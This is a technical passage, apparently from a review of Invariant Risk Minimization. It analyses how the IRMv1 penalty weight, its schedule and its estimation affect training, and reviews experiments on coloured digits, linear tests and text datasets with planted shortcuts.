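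A second minimum also appears in classification. With logistic loss, a logit of $\pm b$, and a single feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time, as digit shape does in the coloured-digits task, ERM gives $b = 1.10$. The second minimum appears once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16, and for large $\lambda$ it lies near $b = 2/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the top of the barrier between the two minima approaches $b = 0.52$, a little under half the ERM logit.

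*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a GitHub project that tries to reproduce the coloured-digits experiment, describes such a collapse as the most common failure. When the penalty weight is too high, the network converges to the same output for every image, and accuracy stays at 50% in all environments. When the weight is too low, the result is ordinary ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment. Starting with a weight of zero and increasing it slowly from epoch to epoch helped most, but training could still be quite unstable from one random seed to another.

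A logit of 0.00002 with the right sign still gives the right class, so the one-parameter calculation alone does not imply 50% accuracy. In a real network, though, a bias term only slightly larger than that logit would put every image in the same class. If the two classes are equally common, a constant logit $c$ has the derivative $c\,(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, and this is zero only at $c = 0$. The README's explanation for the zero penalty, that any classifier is ideal when the representation is constant, is therefore too broad for IRMv1.

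### The schedule for coloured digits

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released for coloured digits trains for 501 steps, each on all 50,000 training images. The penalty weight is 1 before step 190 and about 91,257 from step 190 onwards. The README of *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes the original schedule as starting at 0 rather than 1.

The difference hardly matters, because a weight of 1 is far too low to create a trap in either of the one-parameter models or to change what the network learns. In the cows and camels example, which has the same percentages as coloured digits, a weight of 1 raises the loss of the classifier that relies on the background by less than 2%. A weight of 91,257 adds about 1,400 to that loss.

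The value 91,257.186 is too odd to be a theoretical constant, and nothing suggests that its exact size matters. One later adaptation of the script uses 191,257.186, which looks like a typo because the decimals and every other training setting are the same.

#### Dividing the loss by the weight

After the switch, the code divides the whole loss by the penalty weight, so the risk has a coefficient of 1/91,257 and the penalty a coefficient of 1. This doesn't move the minimum, but it shrinks the gradient. In the one-parameter model at $b = 0.9$, the slope is $-0.1$ under ERM and becomes $-14.5$ when $\lambda$ is set to 100. Dividing the loss by 100 reduces the slope to $-0.145$.

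For plain gradient descent, dividing the loss by $\lambda$ amounts to reducing the learning rate. Near $b = 1$, the undivided loss has curvature $1 + 2\lambda$, so training is stable only if the learning rate stays below about $1/\lambda$. After the division, the curvature is close to 2 for any large $\lambda$, so the same learning rate works for all of them.

The coloured-digits code uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a constant factor in the loss cancels out almost entirely. Only a sudden change in that factor matters, because Adam's running average of squared gradients adapts slowly. With the usual settings, if the gradient becomes much larger at step 190 and keeps its direction, Adam's updates grow to about 2.8 times the learning rate within 15 steps, or about 4.2 times if the jump comes at step 500. Updates this large could push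 the model back over the barrier just after ERM has moved it across.

The division prevents the burst but can make Adam's steps too small. If it makes the gradient much smaller than it was under ERM, Adam still divides by the old, larger average. For example, if the gradient drops to 1% of its former size at step 190, Adam's steps are still only about 2% of the learning rate by step 500. The model therefore barely changes during the phase meant to remove the spurious feature. This may partly explain why Ahuja and colleagues found that the division does not always help.

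DomainBed handles the jump another way. It creates a new Adam optimizer at the switch, which discards the old averages, and leaves the loss undivided. By default, the weight is 1 for the first 500 steps and 100 afterwards. In hyperparameter searches, DomainBed draws the weight at random between 0.1 and 100,000 and the switching step between 1 and 10,000, both on a logarithmic scale. Since its standard runs last about 5,000 steps, roughly one draw in thirteen puts the switch after the end of training. About 38% of the weights it draws are below 19, the weight above which the shape classifier has a lower loss than the background classifier in the cows and camels example.

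### How long the ERM phase should last

In practice, the model also learns the spurious feature during the ERM phase, and the barrier can keep the penalty from removing that feature as well as the stable one. The one-parameter model doesn't show this problem because its only feature is stable.

In the coloured-digits task, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. With both coded as $\pm1$, the correlations are 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose a model uses only colour and predicts $b$ times the colour under squared error. ERM gives $b = 0.70$. Half the derivative of the risk with respect to the classifier, taken at 1, is $b^2 - 0.8b$ in the first environment and $b^2 - 0.6b$ in the second. The sum of their squares has minima at $b = 0$ and $b = 0.685$, with a maximum between them at $b = 0.365$. Raising $\lambda$ after an ERM phase, however far, therefore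 lowers $b$ only from 0.70 to 0.685. The predictor that ignores colour has a lower penalty, but small steps can't cross the maximum to reach it.

Training can avoid the barrier if the model also uses the digit's shape, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both environments. ERM then gives shape a coefficient of 0.29 and colour a coefficient of 0.60. The penalty can fall continuously along a path from these coefficients to the invariant predictor.

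| Coefficient of shape | Coefficient of colour | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.0144 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.0072 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Between the last two rows, the shape coefficient rises to almost 0.55 and then returns to 0.50. With a large $\lambda$, gradient descent from the ERM solution follows this curve closely. If it starts from zero output instead, the output stays near zero.

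The ERM phase must raise the outputs above some threshold and last long enough for the network to learn the stable feature, since otherwise the network has nothing to use in place of colour. A linear model has both features from the start, but a network has to learn to detect shapes, which takes longer than learning to detect colour.

In two studies, how well IRMv1 and similar penalties worked depended on the ERM pretraining. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* finds that ERM learns both spurious and invariant features, and that further training with objectives such as IRMv1 rarely adds new ones, so the results depend on how well ERM has already learned the invariant features. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Jianyu Zhang, David Lopez-Paz and Léon Bottou (2022) pretrained networks with ERM for different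 numbers of epochs before applying several such penalties, and the final accuracy in the test environment depended strongly on the number of epochs. They propose starting from a network that already contains many different useful features, so that the penalty only has to select among them.

An ERM phase can also last too long. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) argues that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits. It reports that methods that work well in the usual experiments do much worse with a slightly larger model or less training data.

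Suppose a network has memorized its training set, so that every example has the same positive margin $m$. The derivative in each environment is then $-m/(1+e^m)$. Its square is 0.0011 at a margin of 5 and 0.0000002 at a margin of 10. Above a margin of 1.28, the penalty falls as the margin grows, so its gradient points in the same direction as that of ERM. Raising $\lambda$ at this stage makes the network more confident in the labels it has memorized, including the wrong ones. The loss depends only on the margins, so it is the same whether the network fits the labels by colour, by shape or by remembering individual images.

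The switch therefore has to fall within a range of steps that depends on the network and the data. In the original experiment, which used a small fully connected network and 50,000 images, 190 steps was evidently within that range. There is no reason to expect the same number to suit a large pretrained network, which may already have the stable feature before the first step and may also memorize faster.

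### Does a large weight prevent memorization?

If the switch comes early enough, the penalty might stop the network from memorizing at all. *Understanding Domain Generalization* argues this for data with wrong labels, starting from an environment with a single example, where a large $\lambda$ can reverse the ERM gradient. At $\lambda = 100$ the gradient reverses for margins between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training lowers the margin in that range instead of raising it. The paper concludes that for $\lambda$ above 100 the loss on an example oscillates instead of settling at zero, which keeps the network from memorizing wrong labels. The lower limit of the range is about $1/\lambda$, so this is the trap near zero output again, for one example at a time.

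But the argument is exact only if the environment's batch consists of one example. IRMv1 squares an average, and the square of an average over $n$ examples splits into two parts:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_k g_k\Big)^2 = \frac1n\cdot\Big(\text{average of } g_k^2\Big) + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\cdot\Big(\text{average of } g_j g_k \text{ over pairs } j \ne k\Big).$$

Here $g_k$ is the derivative on example $k$. Only the first part penalizes each example for its own derivative, and its effective weight is $\lambda/n$. This part can reverse the gradient on an example only when that weight exceeds about 3.8, so with 64 examples per environment, $\lambda$ must exceed about 240. In the original coloured-digits experiment, with 25,000 images per environment, $\lambda/n$ is 3.65, slightly below that threshold.

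Estimating the penalty by multiplying the derivatives of two half-batches removes the first part, because no example's derivative is multiplied by itself. DomainBed estimates the IRMv1 penalty this way, and *Understanding Domain Generalization* used DomainBed for its experiments. The oscillation of single examples therefore can't be the general explanation of the paper's results.

A network can memorize labels and still easily satisfy the second part of the penalty. Suppose a network predicts each label with 75% confidence in an environment of 25,000 images, a quarter of them mislabeled. If it memorizes one wrong label, moving that example's margin from $-1.1$ to $+1.1$, the average derivative changes by 0.00004. Scaling up all the logits by 0.02% cancels this change and barely changes the risk.

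The experiments do show less memorization, however. After 20,000 training steps, four times the usual number, on coloured digits with 25% wrong labels, a small convolutional network trained with ERM had memorized the wrong labels. Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risk across environments, led to severe memorization. The paper notes that complete memorization would still have been a valid local minimum for both methods, since the loss is then zero in every environment.

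A simpler explanation is that a large penalty weight slows any learning driven by the risk term. Memorizing individual wrong labels lowers the risk but does little to reduce the penalty, so it takes far longer when the penalty dominates the gradient and the optimizer limits the size of each step. This would reconcile the experiment with Lin's warning, because a large weight would delay memorization if applied beforehand but do nothing to undo it afterward. If so, the result may also depend on the number of training steps. No published experiment seems to separate these explanations.

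### Gradual shrinkage and sudden drops

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (August 2026) examines what happens to a feature as the penalty weight increases from one training run to the next. Its method comes from Landau's theory of phase transitions. That theory predicts when a piece of iron becomes magnetic by expressing its energy as a sum of powers of the magnetization. The coefficient of the squared term determines whether the iron is magnetized, and the coefficient of the fourth-power term determines how strongly.

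In the paper's two-layer model, the feature's coefficient is $\beta = w\theta$. (This $w$ is an ordinary trained weight, not the dummy classifier.) Let $a_e$ be the average product of feature and label in environment $e$, let $q_e$ be the average square of the feature, and let a bar denote an average over environments. With weight decay of strength $\mu$ on both weights, the loss without any penalty is, up to a constant,

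$$-\bar a\,w\theta + \tfrac12\,\bar q\,w^2\theta^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\big(w^2+\theta^2\big).$$

For very small weights only the quadratic terms count, and the feature grows from zero if $|\bar a|$ is greater than $\mu$. Some penalties add another quadratic term. A method that matches the average features of all environments does so, and a large enough penalty weight can then remove a feature completely. The IRMv1 penalty is

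$$\lambda\big[\,\overline{a^2}\,\beta^2 - 2\,\overline{aq}\,\beta^3 + \overline{q^2}\,\beta^4\big].$$

Since $\beta$ is itself a product of two weights, $\beta^2$ is already of the fourth order. IRMv1 therefore has no influence on whether the model acquires the feature, only on how large its coefficient becomes. Keeping just the first term, the paper's formula for the trained coefficient becomes

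$$|\beta| \approx \frac{|\bar a| - \mu}{\bar q + 2\lambda\,\overline{a^2}}.$$

With $\bar a = \bar q = \overline{a^2} = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, this is 0.038 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.0004 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. It shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite weight.

Without weight decay, the formula gives almost exactly the second minimum of the one-parameter model, near $1/(2\lambda)$, so the gradual shrinkage that the theory predicts happens inside the trap. The first term does not distinguish spurious features from stable ones, because $\overline{a^2}$ measures how strongly a feature predicts the label, not how much that relation varies. In the coloured-digits task it is 0.5 for colour and 0.25 for shape. For V-REx, the corresponding coefficient is the variance of $a_e$ across environments, provided that a model with zero output has the same risk in each. This variance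 is 0.01 for colour and zero for shape, so near zero output V-REx suppresses only the spurious feature, while IRMv1 suppresses both.

The other two terms matter farther from zero. The $\beta^3$ term lowers the penalty again, and for a stable feature the three terms cancel at $\beta = a/q$, the desired solution. The paper predicts that IRMv1 coefficients may not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises and may drop sharply at large $\lambda$. The one-parameter model shows how such a drop can arise: starting near zero, training ends at $b = 1$ for every $\lambda$ below 4, but at about 0.25 just above 4 and at smaller values as $\lambda$ increases further.

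#### The experimental check

The experiments used the two-layer model, then networks with one, two and three hidden layers, on artificial data with separate stable and spurious features. They used four environments and five random seeds, and each model was trained from scratch at every penalty weight, without annealing. As predicted, the curves for IRMv1 were not monotonic, whereas the penalties with a quadratic term removed the spurious feature at a finite weight. The deeper networks showed the same patterns, but the changes occurred at different penalty weights.

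They also built a version of the digits task with a bright marker in the corner of the image as the spurious feature. The labels are wrong 25% of the time. The marker's correlation with the label is between 0.66 and 0.74 in the four training environments and $-0.70$ in the test environments. They measured how strongly the model responds to the marker, and how well it still recognizes the digits when the marker's effect is averaged out. The second measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

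In one setting, all four environments contain the same digits with the same wrong labels, so only the marker differs between them. ERM has a digit AUC of 0.977 but an AUC of 0.215 in the test environments. V-REx at a weight of 30,000 reduces the response to the marker to 0.6% of its ERM value and keeps the digit AUC at 0.974, which raises the test AUC to 0.735. IRMv1 loses digit information earlier than V-REx as the penalty weight increases. In a second setting, where the environments contain different but closely matched images, the curve for IRMv1 ends where its digit AUC falls to 0.55 or below.

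The formula suggests this, since near zero output the penalty acts on shape as well as on the marker. But the experiment applied the full penalty weight from the first step, and the one-parameter model shows that IRMv1 is most vulnerable in that form. The result confirms that annealing is needed, but gives little evidence about how an annealed run would have compared with V-REx.

### Why weights from different experiments are not comparable

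Published penalty weights differ by a factor of a million, even among a few well-known cases.

| Experiment | Weight | Loss | Penalty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, regression with ten inputs | at most 0.1 | squared error | varies with the analysis |
| DomainBed, default | 100 | cross-entropy | product of two half-batches |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, coloured digits | 91,257 | logistic | square over the full training set |
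| Arjovsky and colleagues, Appendix D regression | 100,000 | squared error | product of two halves of the data |

(The factor of $10^{-5}$ on the risk in the Appendix D code amounts to a weight of 100,000 with the division built in.)

Much of this spread comes from conventions. Multiplying the loss by a constant $k$ multiplies the risk by $k$ but the penalty by $k^2$. Some programs define squared error with a factor of one half, as *From Objectives to What Models Learn* does, and others leave it out. A weight of 100 with the factor is equivalent to a weight of 50 without it. Averaging over environments instead of summing makes no difference if both the risk and the penalty are averaged. If a program sums the risk but averages the penalty, the penalty is four times weaker with four environments.

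The scale of the outputs has a larger effect. In regression, that scale depends on the units of the data. Classification has no units, but the derivative is a product of logit and error, so noisy labels keep the penalty small by keeping the logits small. The effect of a given weight also depends on how the penalty is estimated. If the code squares batch gradients, a weight that is safe with batches of 25,000 images may suppress all outputs with batches of 64.

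The ratio of the chosen weight to the smallest one that could work is more informative than the weight alone. For the percentages used in the coloured-digits experiment, the smallest such weight is about 19. The original weight is about 4,800 times that, and DomainBed's default is about five times. But this calculation requires knowing which feature is spurious, so it can be used to explain an experiment afterwards but not to set the weight for a new problem.

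### Selecting the weight without the test environment

Held-out data from the training environments, which is normally used to choose settings, is unsuitable for choosing $\lambda$. The penalty is meant to give up the accuracy that the spurious feature provides in those environments, so comparing results on that data will select a weight at or near zero. More held-out data would only make this outcome more certain.

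Many experiments use the test environment to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* stops training when accuracy is acceptable in all environments, including the test environment, and acknowledges that this is not good practice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* assumes a small validation set from the test distribution and tries 20 random combinations of settings for each method, in three trials. It warns that 20 may be too few to reproduce the best results of every method. These results show what IRMv1 can do when the experimenter already has data from the test environment.

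The README suggests keeping a separate environment for validation, which brings the minimum to four: two for training, one for validation and one for the final test. This helps only if the spurious relation is weak enough in the validation environment. In the cows and camels example, the background classifier has a lower cross-entropy than the shape classifier in any country where the background matches in more than 77% of photographs. Validating on a country with 78% would therefore select the background classifier, even though that country differs from both training countries.

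## Controlled experiments with known spurious features

An experimenter who adds a spurious feature to the data knows the right predictor in advance. In a simulated regression, they can compare the learned weights with the true ones. In an image or text task, they can reverse the feature's correlation with the label at test time and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Regression with known weights

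Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the two-input problem, with ten causes of the label, ten effects of it and random weights connecting them. Three either-or choices give eight setups. The learner receives either the inputs or a scrambled mixture of them. A hidden confounder influences either all the variables or none of them. The noise that varies between environments is in either the label or the effects. Its standard deviation is 0.2, 2 and 5 in the three training environments.

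The paper reports that IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight setups, both for the causes and for the effects, whose weights should be zero. In most setups, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction also gave the effects small weights, but it rejected most of the causes, which led to large errors in their weights. The paper shows these results only as bars on a logarithmic scale.

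The experiment used cross-validation on the third training environment, where the standard deviation is 5, to choose $\lambda$. A example with one cause and one effect shows whether this rule favours invariance. Suppose that ERM trains on the other two environments. Its squared error in the third is 3.2, whether the label noise or the noise in the effect varies. The invariant predictor's error is 25 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the rule favours a small $\lambda$ in the first and a large one in the second. IRMv1 did well in both cases, perhaps because all the candidate values of $\lambda$ were fairly large.

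Later linear tests were less favourable. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), written with three of the four IRM authors, proposed three small problems and a scrambled version of each. Every problem has five stable inputs, five spurious ones and three training environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, the experimenters shuffle the spurious inputs across examples, so only a predictor that ignores them reaches the lowest error.

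The first problem is again a regression on causes and effects. IRMv1 has squared errors of 0.20, 12.0 and 21.3 in the three environments, compared with 1.62, 14.3 and 24.2 for ERM. An oracle, which trains on data with the spurious inputs shuffled, has errors of 0.05, 11.3 and 19.9. The other two problems are classification tasks. On these, IRMv1 misclassifies between 42% and 50% of the test examples, which is no better than ERM, and the oracle makes no errors.

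The two failures seem to have different causes. In one task, the stable inputs are a hundred times smaller than the spurious ones, so using them takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. In the other, three environments are too few for five spurious inputs. The bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires six, and IRMv1 comes close to the best possible accuracy on that task with about six. Aubin and colleagues also chose all settings by the error on held-out data from the training environments, which tends to select a small $\lambda$.

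Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, also studied the linear case. They report that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable, and that it can then do worse than ERM in new environments. So using a linear model is not enough to make IRMv1 reliable.

### Coloured digits

The best-known result for IRMv1 comes from handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green, so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. IRMv1 training began with ERM. Over ten runs, IRMv1 reached an accuracy of 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for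 ERM. A model given no colour information reached 73.0% in the test environment, and the flipped labels limit any such model to 75%. IRMv1 therefore removed most, but not all, of the reliance on colour. At very high and very low logits, the same logit still corresponded to different label frequencies in different environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples there.

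Choe and colleagues varied this design in 2020. They first changed how much the two training environments differed in how often colour matched the label, keeping the average at 80%. IRMv1 beat ERM with any gap between the environments. It did better than guessing once the gap reached five percentage points, and it approached the 70.6% accuracy of a colour-blind model as the gap widened.

More environments did not help. With match rates between 70% and 90%, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a theoretical reason to expect something similar. In their linear model with Gaussian data, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

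$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how far the spurious features shift between them. Doubling the shift therefore saves as much data as quadrupling the number of environments. The result assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, so a large shift in one feature does not expose another that hardly moves.

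A further experiment made shape, the stable feature, less stable by flipping different proportions of the labels in the two environments. A difference of five percentage points did not reduce test accuracy, which was 70.4%. At ten points, shape was exactly as unstable as colour, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Beyond that, the network relied mainly on colour. IRMv1 appears to favour whichever feature varies less, even if neither is the one the experimenter considers genuine.

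IRMv1's advantage over ERM disappears when the stable feature is strong enough. With no flipped labels, ERM had a test accuracy of 92.7% and IRMv1 had 91.0%, even though Choe and colleagues trained IRMv1 for twenty times the usual number of steps. A colour-blind model reached 97.9%, so colour still reduced accuracy somewhat, even with the penalty.

The last variation increased the number of classes, with one colour per class and a separate dummy multiplier for each output.

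| Classes | ERM, test | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | Colour-blind model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6% | 71.4% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 82.2% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 83.4% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a model that neither uses colour nor memorizes labels cannot exceed 75% training accuracy. The IRMv1 networks with five and ten classes exceed it by seven and eight points, so they evidently still use colour. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since the colour-blind models reach only 73.2% in training. Choe and colleagues suggest that the penalty weakens when it sums squared gradients over more outputs. The same $\lambda$ may also be too small for more classes, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

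### Three ways to create a shortcut in text

Choe and colleagues also applied the design to text. They ended most positive sentences from film reviews with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. When the test data reversed this pattern, ERM had an accuracy of 30.4% and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). However, they chose $\lambda$ and the other settings to maximise the lowest accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed punctuation.

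Grunenwald and colleagues ask whether it matters how a shortcut arises. They compare three mechanisms on three datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance).

- **Label-generated.** After flipping a fifth of the labels, they insert a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word. The word agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test environment.
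- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. Its influence on the label is the same everywhere. The word misreports the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test environment.
- **Selection bias.** They leave the texts unchanged and choose which ones to include. The shortcut is the star rating for book reviews and the length for articles and plots. In the two training environments, 70% and 90% of the texts have the value typical of their class. In the test environment, none do.

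#### Why a linear head stays close to the theory

The frozen DistilBERT encoder turns each text into 768 fixed numbers. When these numbers are treated as the inputs and there are two classes, the trainable layer is exactly the linear predictor in Theorem 4, so the theorem applies however complicated the encoder is.

The frozen encoder also avoids two difficulties of training deep networks. The model doesn't have to learn the stable feature during training, because the encoder either represents it already or never will. And 768 weights are too few to memorize 70,000 or more training texts, so the overfitting Lin warned about hardly arises. Neither advantage carries over to a fully fine-tuned language model, which the paper lists as a limitation.

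The guarantee for new environments is much weaker. With two environments, the penalty is zero on a set of about 766 dimensions, and Theorem 9 would require 676 environments for a representation of rank 100. Two may be enough here because the planted spurious feature is simple. Switching between two inserted words probably shifts the embedding mostly along one direction, and the bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires only two environments when there is one spurious feature.

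#### Results for the nine combinations

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds. "In-distribution" means held-out texts with the same shortcuts as the training texts. $\lambda$ is 100 throughout.

| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | IRMv1, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | IRMv1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
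| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

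In all nine rows, IRMv1 has higher OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lower in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

In eight of the nine rows, IRMv1 is less accurate OOD than in-distribution, by between 1.5 and 19.5 points. Some of this gap is probably due to leftover weight on the shortcut, as the theory predicts for any finite $\lambda$. But the test texts also differ from the training texts in other ways, and the study has no counterpart to the colour-blind digit model, which is trained without the shortcut, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement IRMv1 achieved.

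The selection-bias results differ from those of Ahuja and colleagues, who found no clear winner between ERM and IRMv1 when selection linked colour to digit. The selection in that study produced only a covariate shift. Grunenwald and colleagues select on the label together with the shortcut, which changes the relation between text and label wherever the text leaves the label uncertain. So knowing that a shortcut comes from selection is not enough to predict whether the penalty will help.

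They also varied the gap between the training environments. IRMv1's OOD accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened, as it had for coloured digits, and even a small gap often brought some improvement. With no gap, IRMv1 did no better than ERM, as the linear theory predicts.

### Checking the choice of weight

Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ by comparing OOD accuracy at 50, 75, 100 and 125. The reversed shortcut was therefore used both to tune the method and to measure its success. Held-out data from the training environments would have favoured ERM, which has the higher in-distribution accuracy in every row of the table above.

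This does not explain the largest gains. With label-generated shortcuts and 20% label noise, even the worst of the four weights beats ERM by more than 34 points on every dataset, so anyone who had chosen a value in that range beforehand would have found a large effect. Knowing the range beforehand is harder, and the experiment does not show how to do it.

The paper reports that $\lambda = 100$ was the best or nearly the best weight in 31 of 48 cells, where a cell is one combination of dataset, mechanism, noise rate and shortcut strength. But three datasets, three mechanisms, four noise rates and two strengths make 72 cells, not 48. The published table averages over the two strengths, which leaves 36 cells. A weight of $\lambda = 100$ gives the highest IRMv1 accuracy in six of these and ties for it in one, so it is not clearly the best weight, though it is a reasonable compromise.

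The paper's claim that all the IRM variants consistently outperform ERM is also wrong. In its table, ERM beats all four weights in all twelve confounding cells, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. ERM also beats three of the four weights with label-generated shortcuts on AG News and no label noise. All four weights beat ERM in the remaining 23 cells.

The confounding results are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where ERM's OOD accuracy is 24.4% on AG News, 50.1% on Amazon and 62.2% on IMDB. In the sweep over weights, ERM's OOD accuracy is never below 73.8% on any of these datasets. Perhaps the sweep used weaker shortcuts, but the paper doesn't state their strengths. Until someone explains the difference, the confounding rows are weak evidence that the penalty helps against this kind of shortcut.

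The label-generated results are more consistent, since both tables give the same accuracies to within a point. A smaller problem with the selection-bias results is that the main table's IMDB run may have included label noise. ERM scores 20.9% there, close to the sweep's 20.0% at 20% noise and far from its 54.2% without noise. On Amazon and AG News, ERM's scores in the main table are close to those in the sweep without noise. If the IMDB run did include noise, its gain of 49.2 points is not comparable with the other two. In the sweep without noise, the IMDB gain is 16.5 points.

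Label noise has such a large effect because it weakens the link between the stable features and the label but leaves the shortcut as strong as before. With label-generated shortcuts on AG News, ERM's OOD accuracy falls from 80.7% to 30.9% as the noise rises from zero to 25%, while that of IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ rises from 73.3% to 80.5%. One possible explanation for IRMv1's surprising improvement comes from the two-bit problem, where some spurious predictors have zero penalty if the stable feature agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. AG News topics are easy enough to recognize that agreement exceeds this threshold without noise, but it falls below the threshold with 20% noise. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because IMDB shows a similar rise and its genres are harder to recognize.

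Accuracy in the sweep can also drop abruptly as the penalty weight increases. With selection bias on AG News and 20% noise, it falls from 79.7% at $\lambda = 100$ to 61.2% at $\lambda = 125$. The sweep used a single random seed, so this may be one bad run, but a user could not have foreseen it from the training environments alone.

### Shortcuts with a meaning of their own

Inserted words such as "moon" have nothing to do with book reviews, so Grunenwald and colleagues tried two shortcuts that already carry some meaning in the text, a person's gender and an actor's name.

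#### Gender and profession

Bias in Bios is a collection of about 397,000 short biographies, labeled with each person's profession and gender. The task is to classify biographies into two professions, one mostly male in the dataset and the other mostly female, such as physician and nurse. The share of people who have the majority gender of their profession is 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test environment. The model receives no gender label, but it can infer gender from names and pronouns.

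Mean OOD accuracy over ten pairs of professions rises from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1, and accuracy improves on every pair. For the five pairs whose biographies have the most similar embeddings, the mean rises from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar pairs, from 58.4% to 85.3%. The paper's explanation is that a classifier is more likely to rely on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart.

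The average includes some weak cases. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 improves accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain is 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three seeds.

The association between gender and profession occurs naturally, but much of the test is artificial. The experimenters set the association's strength in each environment, reversed it at test time and flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue. They also set $\lambda$ to 1,000, eight times the largest weight in their search, reasoning that the professional vocabulary is a strong signal and the gender cue is diffuse. The paper does not report a sweep for this dataset or describe how the code estimates the penalty. If the code squares the gradient of a batch with 256 examples per environment, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ also penalizes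 the variance of that gradient between examples with a weight of about 3.9, which could account for part of the effect.

#### Actors' names in film reviews

ActorCorr is a set of film reviews in which an actor's name is a cue to the reviewer's opinion. In 5% of the training reviews, the experimenters replace an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. In one environment, Freeman always appears in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones. In the other, this holds for 85% of the replacements. The environments therefore differ in less than 1% of all reviews, which gives the penalty very little signal.

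At test time, each review appears in three versions: without an inserted name, with the name that fits its label, and with the misleading name. OOD accuracy is the accuracy over all three versions combined. Sensitivity to the name is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the version without a name to the version with the misleading name, averaged over positive and negative reviews.

| Method | OOD accuracy | Average drop | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews |
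|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 75$ | 72.6% | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 is about as accurate as ERM (the gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the variation between seeds), but it keeps most of ERM's reliance on the names. At $\lambda = 100$, the average drop is about a quarter of ERM's, and accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Pooled accuracy understates the benefit because it includes reviews where the name happens to fit, and using the name helps ERM on those. On reviews with the misleading name, IRMv1 at $\lambda = 100$ is right 67.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for ERM.

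The average drop at $\lambda = 100$ makes the model look less sensitive than it is. Positive reviews become easier to classify when Sandler's name appears in them, so the name's learned effect has reversed. This gain partly cancels the drop for negative reviews. Ignoring the signs, the average change is 10.0 points at $\lambda = 100$ and 6.3 at $\lambda = 75$, so the model is more sensitive under the strongest penalty than at $\lambda = 75$. The IRMv1 penalty allows such cancellation because it sets one condition per environment, not one per class. The paper suggests that the two names may also have unequal associations in the pretrained encoder, in which case a single weight would suppress them at different rates.

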